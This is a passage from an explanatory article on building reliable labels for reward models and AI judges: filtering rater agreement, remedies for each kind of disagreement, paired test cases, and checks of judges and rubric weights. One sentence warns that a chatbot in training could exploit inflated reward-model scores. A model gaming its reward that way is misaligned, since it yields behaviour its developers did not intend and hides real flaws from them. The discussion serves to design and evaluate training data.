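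Developers can avoid adjudication by keeping only the items on which raters agree. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA did this on a large scale for its reward models. Up to three people had written comments on each chatbot response. A language model turned the comments into yes/no statements about particular qualities, such as whether the code was readable, and had to quote the passage that supported each one. The team discarded the 13.8% of statements that described a quality as partly present. It then kept a statement only if every other annotator had mentioned a similar quality. About 100,000 of the original 1.2 million statements remained.

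Wang and colleagues call this filter "high-precision and low-recall" and consider the loss acceptable because they started with so many statements. Their reward models did very well on two public tests, so heavy filtering didn't prevent useful training. But the filter favours qualities that everyone thinks to mention, such as clarity and accuracy. If only one annotator noticed a subtle recommendation in a reply, the filter would discard that observation even if it was right.

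The team filtered its own test, PrincipleBench, in a similar way, keeping only labels on which all three annotators agreed. This makes the labels more trustworthy but the test easier. In the earlier example, raters are unanimous on 60% of conversations and evenly split on the rest, so the accuracy ceiling is 80%. Three raters will all agree on the clear conversations and, by chance, on a quarter of the divided ones. Keeping only unanimous labels therefore raises the ceiling to 93% without any model improving on the disputed cases.

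Discarding those cases from training carries a different risk. The reward model's scores for index-fund remarks would then depend on what it had learned from other conversations, and a chatbot in training could exploit those scores if they were too high.

### A working order for a team

A team should begin with a random sample of a few hundred conversations and add some that the current reward model scores with low confidence. About ten people should label each conversation independently. Each rater should highlight the words behind the label and say whether the opposite answer would also be reasonable. Labeling this way is too expensive for a whole training set, but it lets the team identify the kind of disagreement.

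| What the team finds | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raters change their answers on a second reading | Average several ratings | More labels |
| Raters agree once they have the same facts | Show the whole conversation and supply missing facts | Slower rating |
| Raters answer a general question about the rule differently | Ask the rule's authors to decide and record their reason | The ruling may narrow the rule |
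| Raters highlight the same words and rank replies alike, but draw the line in different places | Supply binding precedents from both sides of the line | Somebody must decide those cases well |
| Most raters accept both answers | Keep a soft label, or set a policy for doubtful cases | A weaker or more arbitrary penalty |
| Groups of raters want different standards | Choose the jury openly | Many labels per rater, and information about their backgrounds |

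The team should try the first two remedies before the others, because neither precedents nor a ruling will help a rater who missed a sentence. It should then label a new sample to check whether the remedy worked, since agreement on conversations the team has already discussed is weak evidence that it did.

Next, the team has to test the labels against the rule's purpose, using cases where the wording and the purpose point to different answers. The team could follow TenetBench, which pairs each improper request with a legitimate one that has the same setting and characters. For the sharper financial-advice rule in the worked example, a pair could consist of the translated gold advertisement, which the rule wrongly forbids, and the remark about index funds, which it wrongly permits, with the same user in both. The people who wrote the rule should decide the correct labels before any rater or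 model sees the cases.

Another way to check whether an AI judge uses the rule at all is to replace the rule with an irrelevant one. A judge that kept reporting violations would be reacting to the answer's general tone or topic. Anichkov and colleagues took 300 answers that their judge had called violations and replaced the clause with one from another profession's code. The judge changed its verdict to "not violated" for 91% of them. With a different clause from the same code, it did so for only 69%, partly because some of those clauses also applied to the answers.

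Rubrics need a check on their weights as well. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, had a language model play five experts and judge whether each criterion was essential to its task. In 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight, so a response could fail the most important requirements and still score well. Simulated experts may share blind spots, so people who know the rule's purpose should make the final judgement. Asking a model what is wrong with a rubric worked poorly. In a test set where most rubrics had a planted fault, Claude Opus 4.8 classified 57% correctly and recognised only 18% of the sound ones as sound.

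The team should finalize the rule, the precedents and any judge's instructions before the final test. Anichkov and colleagues froze their judge before collecting any human labels, so they could not keep adjusting it until it matched the labels. Specially written cases can reveal where a rule's wording departs from its purpose, but only a random sample can show how often this happens in real conversations. The team should draw new samples as training changes the chatbot's replies.
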